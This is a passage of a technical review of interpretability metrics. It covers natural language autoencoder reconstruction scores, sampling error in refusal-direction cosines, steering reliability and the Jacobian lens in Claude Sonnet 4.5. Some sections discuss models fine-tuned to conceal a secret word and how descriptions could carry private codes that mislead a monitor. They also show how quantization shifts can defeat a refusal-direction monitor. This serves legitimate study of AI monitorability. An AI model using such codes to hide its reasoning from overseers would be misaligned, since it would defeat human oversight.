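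High recall does not require a complete description either. Suppose the 3,584 coordinates of a Qwen activation all had equal variance, and a reconstruction copied a tenth of them exactly and set the rest to their averages. Its FVE would be 0.10. If the total variance were 1, the reconstruction's centred dot product would be about 0.1 with the right activation and typically about 0.005 in magnitude with a wrong one, so the right activation would nearly always rank first. The margin would be smaller in real activations, where a few directions hold much of the variance.

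### Changing the reference data

Because FVE divides by the variance, the same errors can look good against a varied set of activations and terrible against a narrow one. For an average cosine of 0.90, the formula above gives:

| Squared length of the mean (m²) | Variance | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −1 |

kitft gives an FVE of 0.752 for Qwen2.5-7B on training data that were half chatbot conversations and half web text. The same NLA did much worse on competition maths problems. That test compared each reconstruction with the average activation for the maths problems, with all activations taken just before the model's answer. The reconstruction was better than the average for only 10 of 39 easy problems that Qwen solved.

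The descriptions still distinguished between the problems, but they contained almost no information about the numbers in them. Much of the error was an offset shared by the reconstructions, whose average differed from that of the originals. When the researchers corrected this offset, more than three quarters of the reconstructions on a set of 123 easy problems had lower error than the average activation. An offset lowers FVE, but it doesn't affect whether matched descriptions do better than shuffled ones, since both sets of reconstructions have it.

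The choice of reference also matters when comparing a model with its fine-tuned versions. Suppose the average squared error is 0.2 for both, but the variance is 0.5 in the original and 0.8 in the fine-tuned model. If FVE were calculated using each model's own variance, it would rise from 0.60 to 0.75 with no improvement in the reconstructions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* avoids this by calculating the mean and variance once, from the original model's activations on neutral prompts, and using them for every version.

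The researchers tested existing NLAs on models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, using 20 fine-tuned versions of each original model. The table gives the average change in FVE from the original. The last column gives the squared distance that fine-tuning moved the activations on prompts about the secret word, divided by the same reference variance.

| Original model | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts | Median shift, secret-word prompts |
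|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.045 | −0.019 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.048 | −0.045 | 0.516 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.075 | −0.309 | 0.720 |

With a fixed reference, a higher FVE means a smaller squared error. The gains for Qwen are surprising because its NLA was never trained on the fine-tuned versions. Perhaps the fine-tuned versions' activations vary less and are easier to predict.

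A fixed reference makes that explanation hard to rule out, because the best constant guess no longer has an FVE of 0. If the reference variance is 0.5 and a fine-tuned model's own variance is 0.3, guessing that model's average activation every time gives an FVE of 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. Reporting this score alongside the NLA's would show how much the descriptions contribute.

Small changes to a model usually did little harm, and the large drop for Llama occurred where fine-tuning had moved the activations furthest. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens.

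### Does a higher FVE mean a truer description?

Within a training run, a higher FVE often goes with more informative descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests with known answers, and scores generally improved with FVE for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. Between models, however, Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but the best results on four of the five tests, although this could reflect differences between the models themselves.

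Bazzani and Mossing found that results on all their tests improved in the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. They suggest that details useful to a human reader may be replaced by details that improve reconstruction more.

FVE is a worse guide to whether a description's claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

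Robustness tests on Qwen2.5-7B suggest that reconstruction may depend little on whether the descriptions are true. In one test, researchers asked Claude to write false summaries for the warm start. After reinforcement learning, the resulting NLA had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal NLA. A Claude model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. For the normal NLA, that share had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning.

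False descriptions can still help the reconstructor because they vary with the text. A wrong topic may be consistently related to the right one, and Claude nearly always quoted the final words correctly even when told to make things up. A sentence that never changes, by contrast, takes up space and gives the reconstructor no information. When the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps.

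Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the descriptions are true. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "cat" and "dog" in every description and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstructions and their scores don't change, but the descriptions mislead anyone who reads them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this kind by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

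That ordinary meaning may be mostly thematic. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) scores reconstructions by centred cosine, rescaled so that 0 is the average for mismatched activations and 1 is a perfect match. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84. If originals and reconstructions lie equally far from the mean, this corresponds to an FVE of about 2 × 0.84 − 1 = 0.68.

Dingeto then changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. Only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the score stayed high after paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on the general subject.

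Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a description is enough to identify an activation, and that a false description can be enough. Denamganaï tested identification and accuracy separately, using real chatbot conversations. In the scores below, 0% is the score for evidence shuffled between conversations and 100% is the score for a perfect ranking.

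For Qwen2.5-7B, judges using the descriptions or the activations scored 58–74% at picking out the right conversation. When a language model read the descriptions and had to choose between a true account of the conversation and similar false ones, it scored only 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It scored 92–100% when it read the transcript instead.

Rewarding accuracy directly can reduce false claims. Bazzani and Mossing continued training their NLA for 50 steps with an extra reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. Its claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and it got clearly worse only at detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, false claims also became less common, but mostly because the descriptions became vaguer.

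## The refusal direction and the sampling error of cosines

With two classes, the class means differ along a single direction, found by subtracting one mean from the other. This difference-in-means direction always has a class-level FVE of 1, so researchers often compute its cosine with a second estimate of the direction instead.

The refusal direction is a chat model's average activation on a set of harmful requests minus its average activation on a set of harmless ones, with one activation recorded per request at a fixed layer and token position. Two estimates made from different requests will differ even if the model is the same, because each average depends slightly on which requests were used.

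### The expected cosine between two samples

Varshney calculates the size of this effect. Let d be the number of coordinates in an activation and n the number of prompts in each class. Let δ be the length of the true direction, the one that unlimited prompts would give. Let σ be the standard deviation of single activations around their class mean in each coordinate. The separation ρ is δ/σ.

Splitting each class at random into two halves gives two estimates of the direction, one from each half. An average of n/2 activations has a sampling variance of 2σ²/n in each coordinate. Each estimate is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n per coordinate, or 4dσ²/n summed over all d coordinates.

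The halves share no prompts, so their errors are independent and cancel on average in the dot product, leaving δ². But the errors make each estimate longer, with an expected squared length of δ² + 4dσ²/n. Dividing the first by the second gives

expected cosine ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

This is the split-half reliability of Spearman and Brown applied to vectors. It is approximate because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages, but it came within 0.0015 of the simulated value in all eleven settings that Varshney tried.

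Varshney measured ρ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose activations have 1,536 coordinates, using 256 prompts per class. At layer 16, ρ was 61.33, so

κ = 256 × 61.33² / 1,536 ≈ 627

expected cosine ≈ 1/(1 + 4/627) ≈ 0.994

The real halves had an average cosine of 0.9939. At the other five layers tested, the average was between 0.979 and 0.994. A cosine of 0.994 corresponds to an angle of about 6.4°, which is due entirely to the choice of prompts.

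Varshney describes 0.994 as the agreement between two independent runs with n prompts, but each half contains only 128 prompts per class. Two separate samples of 256 would have half the error variance, and their agreement would be 1/(1 + 2/κ), or 0.997.

Activations do not spread equally in every direction, so a ρ of 61 does not mean that the classes lie 61 standard deviations apart along the refusal direction. The formula still works because the expected cosine depends mainly on the total within-class variance, dσ².

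Sampling error also inflates the estimate of ρ, because it lengthens the measured direction. In a simulation with 2,048 coordinates and 256 samples per class, the uncorrected estimate was 5.0 when the true value was 3.0, and 4.0 when it was 0.5. Varshney subtracts the expected error, which changes the estimate at layer 16 only slightly, from 61.43 to 61.33.

The choice of prompts matters more. Some of the original harmless prompts asked for a summary of a missing passage. Fixing these prompts lowered ρ from 40.9 to 34.3 at layer 4 and raised it from 52.5 to 56.1 at layer 24.

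### A published cosine of 0.996

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared refusal directions before and after two kinds of quantization. The cosine between the two directions was 0.996 for both kinds in Llama-2-7B, and 0.990 and 0.994 in Llama-3-8B. The paper concluded that quantized models keep the original direction.

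Whether 0.996 is high depends on the cosine expected between directions from two separate samples in one unchanged model. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 coordinates and its ρ is unknown, so Varshney tries two assumptions based on layer 16 of Qwen: that ρ is the same, or that the separation per coordinate, ρ/√d, is the same. The table gives the expected cosines.

| Prompts per class in each sample | Same ρ | Same ρ/√d |
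|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.958 | 0.984 |
| 128 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| 256 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| 512 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

With 50 prompts per sample, 0.996 is clearly higher than resampling alone would give, but with 512 it is no higher, and under the second assumption it is lower. Readers therefore need the sample size to tell which case applies.

Varshney writes that the sample size behind the 0.996 is unreported, but Chhabra and Khalili describe a setup with 128 training prompts per class. The 0.996 is higher than both values in the table's row for 128 prompts, so quantization probably changed the direction less than a fresh set of prompts would have.

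Their setup describes only one set of prompts, so both directions probably came from the same ones. In that case the sampling errors are largely shared, and an unchanged direction should score close to 1. Shared errors can also make two different directions look alike. Suppose the errors are identical and the true directions have equal lengths and a cosine of c. With n prompts per class, the squared length of the error is 2dσ²/n, or 2/κ times δ², so

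expected cosine ≈ (c + 2/κ) / (1 + 2/κ)

With 128 prompts and Qwen's ρ, κ is about 118, and an observed cosine of 0.996 implies that c is about 0.996 too. If ρ were 1, κ would be 0.03, and the same cosine would imply a c of 0.74. So the sample size and the separation matter even when both models are run on the same prompts. But if Llama's separation is at all close to Qwen's, the published figure is good evidence that the direction changed very little.

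### Quantized models and their own baselines

Varshney then simulated quantizing Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 8 bits per weight (INT8) and 4 bits per weight (INT4), and recomputed the refusal direction from the same 89 prompts per class.

Quantization errors vary from prompt to prompt, so a quantized model can give a noisier estimate of the refusal direction even if the true direction is unchanged. A baseline from the full-precision model would not include this extra noise. Varshney therefore measured a split-half cosine within each quantized model, averaged over 200 random splits.

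| Model | Cosine with full precision | Own split-half cosine | Varshney's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 0.9999 | 0.9827 | No movement detected |
| INT4 | 0.9647 | 0.9803 | Direction rotated |

A result counts as a rotation if the cosine is more than two standard deviations below the model's own baseline. For INT4 the standard deviation was 0.0052, and the cosine of 0.9647 was below the threshold of 0.9699. This is a demanding test because the baseline compares two halves of the prompt set, which are smaller and share no prompts, while the two directions being tested come from the same full set. The evidence for a rotation of about 15° at INT4 is therefore strong for this model.

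Varshney does not conclude that INT8 preserved the direction, because the test cannot detect a drop of less than about 0.01. This seems too cautious. The two estimated directions differ by less than 1°, and κ is about 218 here, so shared sampling error could hide only a small difference between the true directions. They could be far apart only if the quantization errors had almost exactly cancelled a real change.

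A cosine near 1 does not rule out changes that matter. Suppose a monitor takes the dot product of each activation with the refusal direction and flags a request if the result exceeds a threshold. If quantization adds the same vector to every activation, the difference in means stays the same, and so does the refusal direction, but every score shifts by the dot product of the added vector with that direction.

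In a simulation of such a shift, accuracy fell from 0.735 to 0.550 while the AUC stayed at 0.804, because the ranking of the scores did not change. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney weakened the signal along the direction, resetting the threshold recovered only 17–37%. Varshney recommends regressing the quantized model's scores on the original model's to distinguish a shift from a weakened signal.

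### From average directions to single prompts

More prompts bring the split-half cosine closer to 1 without making single activations any less varied. Varshney's measurements are enough to calculate the between-class share b. With two classes of equal size, each class mean lies δ/2 from the overall mean, so the between-class variance is δ²/4. The within-class variance is dσ², and therefore

b = (δ²/4) / (δ²/4 + dσ²) = ρ² / (ρ² + 4d)

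At layer 16, b is 0.38, so the harmful or harmless label leaves 62% of the variance of single activations unexplained. At layer 12, where ρ is 32.87, b is 0.15 and the label leaves 85% unexplained, even though the split-half cosine there is 0.979.

The same numbers also determine how well the direction fits individual pairs of prompts. If we subtract the activation of a random harmless prompt from that of a random harmful prompt, the typical cosine between this difference and the true direction is 1/√(1 + 2d/ρ²), which is 0.74 at layer 16 and 0.51 at layer 12.

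### Agreement among pairs and steering success

An average direction may have less effect when the individual differences it averages point in dissimilar directions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* using steering, which adds a difference-in-means vector to a model's activations to make some behaviour more likely.

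They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about a different behaviour or attitude. Each question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that does not. For honesty, a question might ask whether the sky is often blue, and "Yes" would be the matching answer. In the main setup, they appended each answer in turn, recorded the layer 13 activation at the answer token, and subtracted one activation from the other. The steering vector was the average of 250 such differences.

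They then steered the model on 500 new questions and measured how the gap between its scores for the two answers changed. The average change was in the intended direction, but for about a third of the questions the gap moved the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 sets.

The sets differed in directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. Sets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The differences pointed in similar directions in the six sets where steering worked best, but were scattered in the six where it worked worst, with some at right angles to the steering vector.

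Each difference is part of the average it is compared with, which raises its cosine with that average. If 250 differences of equal length were all at right angles to one another, each would still have a cosine of 1/√250, or about 0.06, with their mean.

Braun (2026) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that agreement also depends on how the activations are paired. As with the translated maths problems, different pairings would change the individual differences but not their average.

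Braun also tested how quickly the average difference stabilizes as pairs are added. For each set of questions, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of those pairs. With 150 pairs, the average cosine exceeded 0.95 for most sets. Because the reference includes the pairs in each subset, even unrelated differences of equal length would give a cosine of √(150/500), or 0.55.

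This test can give a cosine of 0.95 even when the individual differences agree only weakly. Suppose each difference is the true direction plus independent error. With 150 pairs, the expected cosine reaches 0.95 once a single difference has a cosine of just 0.20 with the true direction. The average would then look stable even though the true direction accounts for only about 4% of each difference's squared length.

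Braun found that steering vectors settled faster for sets where steering worked better, which fits the link between agreement and steering. The individual differences in those sets also tended to be longer. But in sets where steering worked poorly, the individual differences were long relative to the steering vector, because differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel in the average.

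Two steering vectors with a low cosine can still have similar effects. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. Across formats, vectors for the same behaviour had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format clearly worked better than the rest. Sampling error cannot explain the low cosines, since vectors from 200–500 examples in the same format had cosines above 0.99. One likely reason is that the activation comes from before the answer in some formats and from the answer itself in others.

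Steering was also more reliable where the two kinds of answer were better separated along the steering direction. The researchers measured this separation with the discriminability index d′, which is the distance between the two means along that direction divided by the standard deviation of the activations along it. Unlike b, d′ does not depend on variance in other directions.

These results come from one model and one layer, and the correlations are across sets of questions, so they do not show that steering fails on the particular questions whose differences disagree with the average. Low agreement could also come from the test format. If the matching answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, the difference between the letters points one way in some pairs and the opposite way in others. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) had already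 found that spurious biases can strongly affect how well steering works on a given input, and that success depends more on the dataset than on the model.

Later work extends these measures to more settings. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) compares steering success with several separation measures for each combination of dataset and layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses activation geometry, including d′, to narrow the search for good steering settings.

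### Cosines between output-word vectors

More data reduces sampling error, but some cosines are hard to interpret even when the vectors are known exactly. A language model's score for token w is f·u_w, where f is the last activation and u_w is the token's vector, or unembedding. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of token w = exp(f·u_w) / Σ_v exp(f·u_v)

*What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026) proves that the cosine between two tokens' unembeddings gives no information about the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. For any two tokens, one can build another model that assigns the same probabilities as the original on every input, but in which the cosine between the two unembeddings is 1 or −1.

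The construction adds one fixed vector t to every unembedding. Each score then changes by the same amount, f·t, which cancels in the softmax. For example, take the unembeddings (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8:

| Vector added to every unembedding | First token | Second token | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| (−1.5, −1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| (−3, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | 1 |

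The second vector minus the first is (−1, 1) in every row, so the difference between the two scores is the same for any activation.

Centring the unembeddings removes this freedom. But *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) shows that two tokens can still both be likely on the same input when their unembeddings have a low cosine. Suppose a model has three tokens with the centred unembeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two have a cosine of 0, but an activation of (5, 5) gives each of them a probability of almost 50%.

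Fixing the vectors' lengths does not solve the problem either. Two unembeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99 differ by a vector of length 0.14. If an activation of length 50 points along that difference, the two tokens' scores differ by about 7, and one token is more than 1,000 times as likely as the other.

Cosines are more informative for a sigmoid classifier, which decides separately whether each label applies. Nielsen and Grivas show that the full set of cosines between its label vectors determines which combinations of labels it can produce. Finding which rankings of the labels a softmax classifier can produce requires the cosines between differences of unembeddings, because one token outranks another when f has a positive dot product with the first token's unembedding minus the second's.

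The result therefore affects studies that use cosines between unembeddings to explain which tokens a model gives high probability in the same contexts. It does not apply to cosines between input embeddings or between activations and their reconstructions. It also does not affect refusal directions, because they are differences in means, which stay the same when the same vector is added to every activation.

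Stretching the coordinates can also change cosines, including those between differences. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems that score an item by the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Tripling one coordinate of every item vector and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by three leaves all the scores unchanged. But it turns the item vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0, into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. For one type of training, every such rescaling fits the data equally well, and one of them makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0.

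Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the ambiguity disappears if the vectors are constrained to length 1. The constraint has to be part of training, because rescaling the vectors afterwards doesn't change their cosines.

Cain (2026) makes a similar point about hidden layers, where an invertible linear map can change the cosines between activations without changing the network's output if the later weights undo the map. Transformers allow fewer such maps because they rescale the residual stream according to its length. A model and its quantized copy also share coordinates, so comparing their refusal directions by cosine is reasonable. A raw cosine would mean little between directions from two separately trained models, which have no shared coordinates.

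## Verbalizable concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A small share of an activation's variance can have a large effect on a model's output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to words the model could later produce. Together, a few of these directions explain little of the variance in either a single activation or an average one, but replacing the part they explain changes the model's answers far more often than replacing the rest.

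### From a word to a direction

The method is called the Jacobian lens. Adding a tiny vector v to the residual stream at one layer and token position changes the final activations at that position and later ones. For small v, this change is a linear function of v, and the matrix that describes it is called the Jacobian. The researchers computed Jacobians at many positions in 1,000 short texts and averaged them into one matrix J per layer.

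On average, adding v therefore changes the score of a token with unembedding u_w by roughly

u_w · (J v) = (Jᵀ u_w) · v

The vector Jᵀ u_w is the lens direction for token w. Averaged over many contexts, moving an activation along this direction makes the model more likely to produce w now or later. Comparing an activation with every lens direction gives a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

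The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has coordinates, and the lens directions typically span the whole residual stream. The J-space is the smaller set of points formed by adding a few lens directions, usually at most 25, with nonnegative coefficients.

This set is not a linear subspace. For example, if a plane has lens directions pointing north, east and south-west, and only one direction is allowed at a time, the J-space is three rays from the origin. Any two of the directions span the plane, but adding a point on the north ray to one on the east ray gives a point outside the set.

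The J-space part of a vector is the nearest point in the set, which the researchers approximate by adding lens directions one at a time. The nearest point is at right angles to the remainder, so the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the vector, as they do for a projection.

### A low score for activations and for averages

The researchers chose how many lens directions to use on single activations by adding directions until another one explained no more additional variance than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this happened at about 25 directions. These directions explained at most 10 percentage points more variance than a random set of the same size. The researchers sometimes describe this difference as the share of variance the lens directions explain, but the full share also includes the amount the random set explains.

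They also measured how much of a concept vector the lens directions capture. To get each concept's vector, they prompted the model with "Tell me about [concept]", recorded the activation just before the response, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Sixteen lens directions captured a median of 6–7% of a concept vector's squared length. This figure has no random baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, the best 16 of 16,384 random directions would capture about 4% of a random vector's squared length, so some of the 6–7% may come from having many directions to choose from.

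Each of these concept vectors comes from a single prompt, and only the subtracted baseline is an average. In a later experiment, the researchers used true class means. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same unstated concept, such as China, through different clues, and then subtracted the average over all concepts. For the resulting vectors, 25 lens directions explained roughly 10–15% of the variance.

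Averaging over prompts removes much of the within-class spread, so that spread cannot be the main reason for the low score. In the rule FVE(single) = b × FVE(class), FVE(class) is already small. If b were 0.10, predicting each activation from the J-space part of its class mean would give an FVE of only 0.010–0.015.

Cosine similarity also makes the J-space part look unimportant. If that part has 6.5% of a concept vector's squared length, its cosine with the whole vector is √0.065 ≈ 0.25. The remainder's cosine with the whole vector is √0.935 ≈ 0.97, so by either variance explained or cosine similarity, the remainder could almost replace the original.

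### Swapping the two parts

In the main causal test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If it was about to answer "soccer", for example, they replaced the soccer vector with the rugby vector at every token position. They counted the swap as a success if the new item rose from outside the model's top ten outputs into the top five.

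Swaps succeeded 88% of the time with the pure lens directions, 59% with only the J-space parts of the concept vectors, and 5% with only the remainders. The researchers scaled all the changes to the same length.

Scaling the two changes to equal length makes the test a comparison of their directions. Without scaling, the remainder would have made a change nearly four times as long as the J-space part (0.97 compared with 0.25), and any difference in success could have come from size as well as direction.

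However, scaling both parts to the same length doesn't measure how much each contributes at its natural size. Suppose the effect on the output grows in proportion to length, and the J-space part is ten times as effective per unit of length. At natural sizes the effects are 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and 1 × 0.97 = 0.97, so the J-space part has only about 2.6 times the effect of the remainder. If it were only three times as effective per unit, the remainder would have the larger total effect. The success rates of 59% and 5% don't measure the true ratio, because a swap counts as a success only if it pushes the new item past a threshold.

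A second experiment partly fills this gap. The researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, added a concept at various strengths, and asked the model what it detected. The J-space part led to correct reports nearly as often as the pure lens directions did. The remainder led to few correct reports, even when added at several times the strength, which is about the natural difference in length between the two parts.

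The researchers found that, in the middle layers, the next layer's MLP (the component that processes each token position separately) amplified lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. If the same factor applied to the J-space part of a concept vector, and the remainder behaved like a random direction, their contributions to the MLP's output would have squared lengths of 0.065 × 10² = 6.5 and 0.935. The small J-space part would then supply 87% of the total. This is only a rough guide, because MLPs are nonlinear and the researchers tested each direction in isolation.

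### Effects beyond naming the word

The lens selects directions that make the model produce a word, so they should control which word it produces. Questions with an unstated intermediate step are a harder test. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction in the prompt about webs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

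Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept to work out the answer, even though the lens direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8".

The researchers then split the class means described above and tried each part on 90 questions:

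| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item, new item in top five | Two-step question, new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder does much better on two-step questions, so it does have an effect. The last row gives the result of a test of whether this effect later passes through the J-space. The researchers swapped the remainder while keeping the activation's original coordinates along the concept's lens directions.

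The 0% is weak evidence because, near the output, a word's lens direction is almost the same as its unembedding. If the researchers held the direction fixed all the way to the last layers, they nearly fixed the word's score directly. The 6% is more informative because the model has to produce a different word from the one whose direction they held fixed.

Other outputs depend on information outside the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" after a Spanish passage, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

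Character counts showed a similar split. When asked for the length of a line, the model output 46, and swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the output to 65. When the model only had to continue the text with suitable line breaks, no numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap did not affect where it broke the line. Editing the character-count subspace did move line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a model can use a count that the lens does not show.

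A broader test removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to produce next. Removing them over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. The J-space therefore matters more for some tasks than for others, even though its share of the variance is always small.

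### The name and the single-token limit

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) stress in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the "J-space" is "not even a linear subspace", and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say the same in their definition. The term has nonetheless led some readers to assume that the researchers found a low-dimensional subspace.

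The distinction affects the variance figures. The J-space's share of variance depends on how many directions the researcher allows, whereas a given linear subspace has a fixed share. With no limits on number or sign, the lens directions could rebuild any activation. The remainder is only what a few word directions fail to capture, so it is not free of word directions.

The lens also has directions only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary, so the lens shows the fragment "black". The remainder of a concept vector may therefore include concepts that the model could put into words but that have no lens direction.

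To cover longer words, the researchers built a second lens from class means. For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged the activations just before the word was due to appear, subtracted the overall mean, and multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. Using this lens to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping only the first token of each name did not.

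The researchers also trained a model to describe activations of Claude Haiku 4.5 in short phrases, much as natural language autoencoders describe activations in longer text. After they rescaled all directions to equal variance, the phrases explained 31% of the variance. This figure is not comparable with the 10% for single activations, because rescaling changes the total variance from which the percentage is calculated.

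### Commentaries and replications

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the result a landmark but question how closely the J-space matches a human workspace, partly because 25 active concepts seemed too many when human working memory holds about three or four. Later tests with lists of unrelated words found only one or two list words at a time in a single layer, and about six across layers. The 25 lens directions therefore often describe different aspects of the same idea.

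Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that models store intermediate results in a shared format. He regards the lens as a noisy approximation of that format and expects the noise to matter more for interventions than for reading concepts.

Nanda's team tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping lens directions had a weak but positive effect on which item the model named, and tests with multilingual prompts and typing errors also worked. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, perhaps because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and the pairs too closely related, as with France and Paris. The team does not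 report the equal-length comparison of the two parts, so only Anthropic's own experiments support the 59% and 5% figures.

The lens did less well on GPT-2. The logit lens, an older method that multiplies a middle-layer activation directly by the unembeddings, was better at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The two methods nearly tied at the remaining layer.

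This is consistent with the results for Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the network. But the Jacobian lens was better at finding known intermediate concepts on all six sets of prompts, and its directions had larger causal effects. The GPT-2 study tested neither of these, but it found that the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. That result is harder to dismiss because the lens averages over effects on later tokens.

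Massive activations may have made the GPT-2 lens worse. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text when fitting the lens improved the correct token's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. The logit lens still performed much better.

### Concept directions and low variance

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) looked for a general link between concepts and low variance in 17 language models. For each of 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as male and female nouns or verbs in two tenses, they averaged the differences between the paired words' final-layer activations.

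They then sorted directions by how much the model's unembeddings vary along them, from most to least, and selected directions from the top until these accounted for half of the concept direction's squared length. The score is the share of unembedding variance along the selected directions. A high score means that much of the concept direction lies where the unembeddings vary little.

| Model | Concept directions | Random directions |
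|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 0.926 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.964 | 0.796 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 |

On average, half of a concept direction's squared length lay in directions that together accounted for about 7% of the variance. Concepts scored clearly higher than random directions in 14 models, but not in the two Llama 3.2 models or OLMoE.

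Acharya and colleagues report the effect in all 17 models using a second measure, but random directions also score below zero on that measure. Subtracting paired words could create the effect by cancelling high-variance parts that the words share, so they also tested SAE features and linear probes, which involve no subtraction, and these scored below zero too. For Qwen2.5-3B, however, the probes scored only slightly lower than random directions (−0.185 versus −0.175).

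Steering results were also mixed. In Gemma-2-2B and two Llama models, at moderate strengths, pushing activations along the high-variance part of a concept direction damaged predictions more than pushing along the low-variance part. Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not show this pattern.

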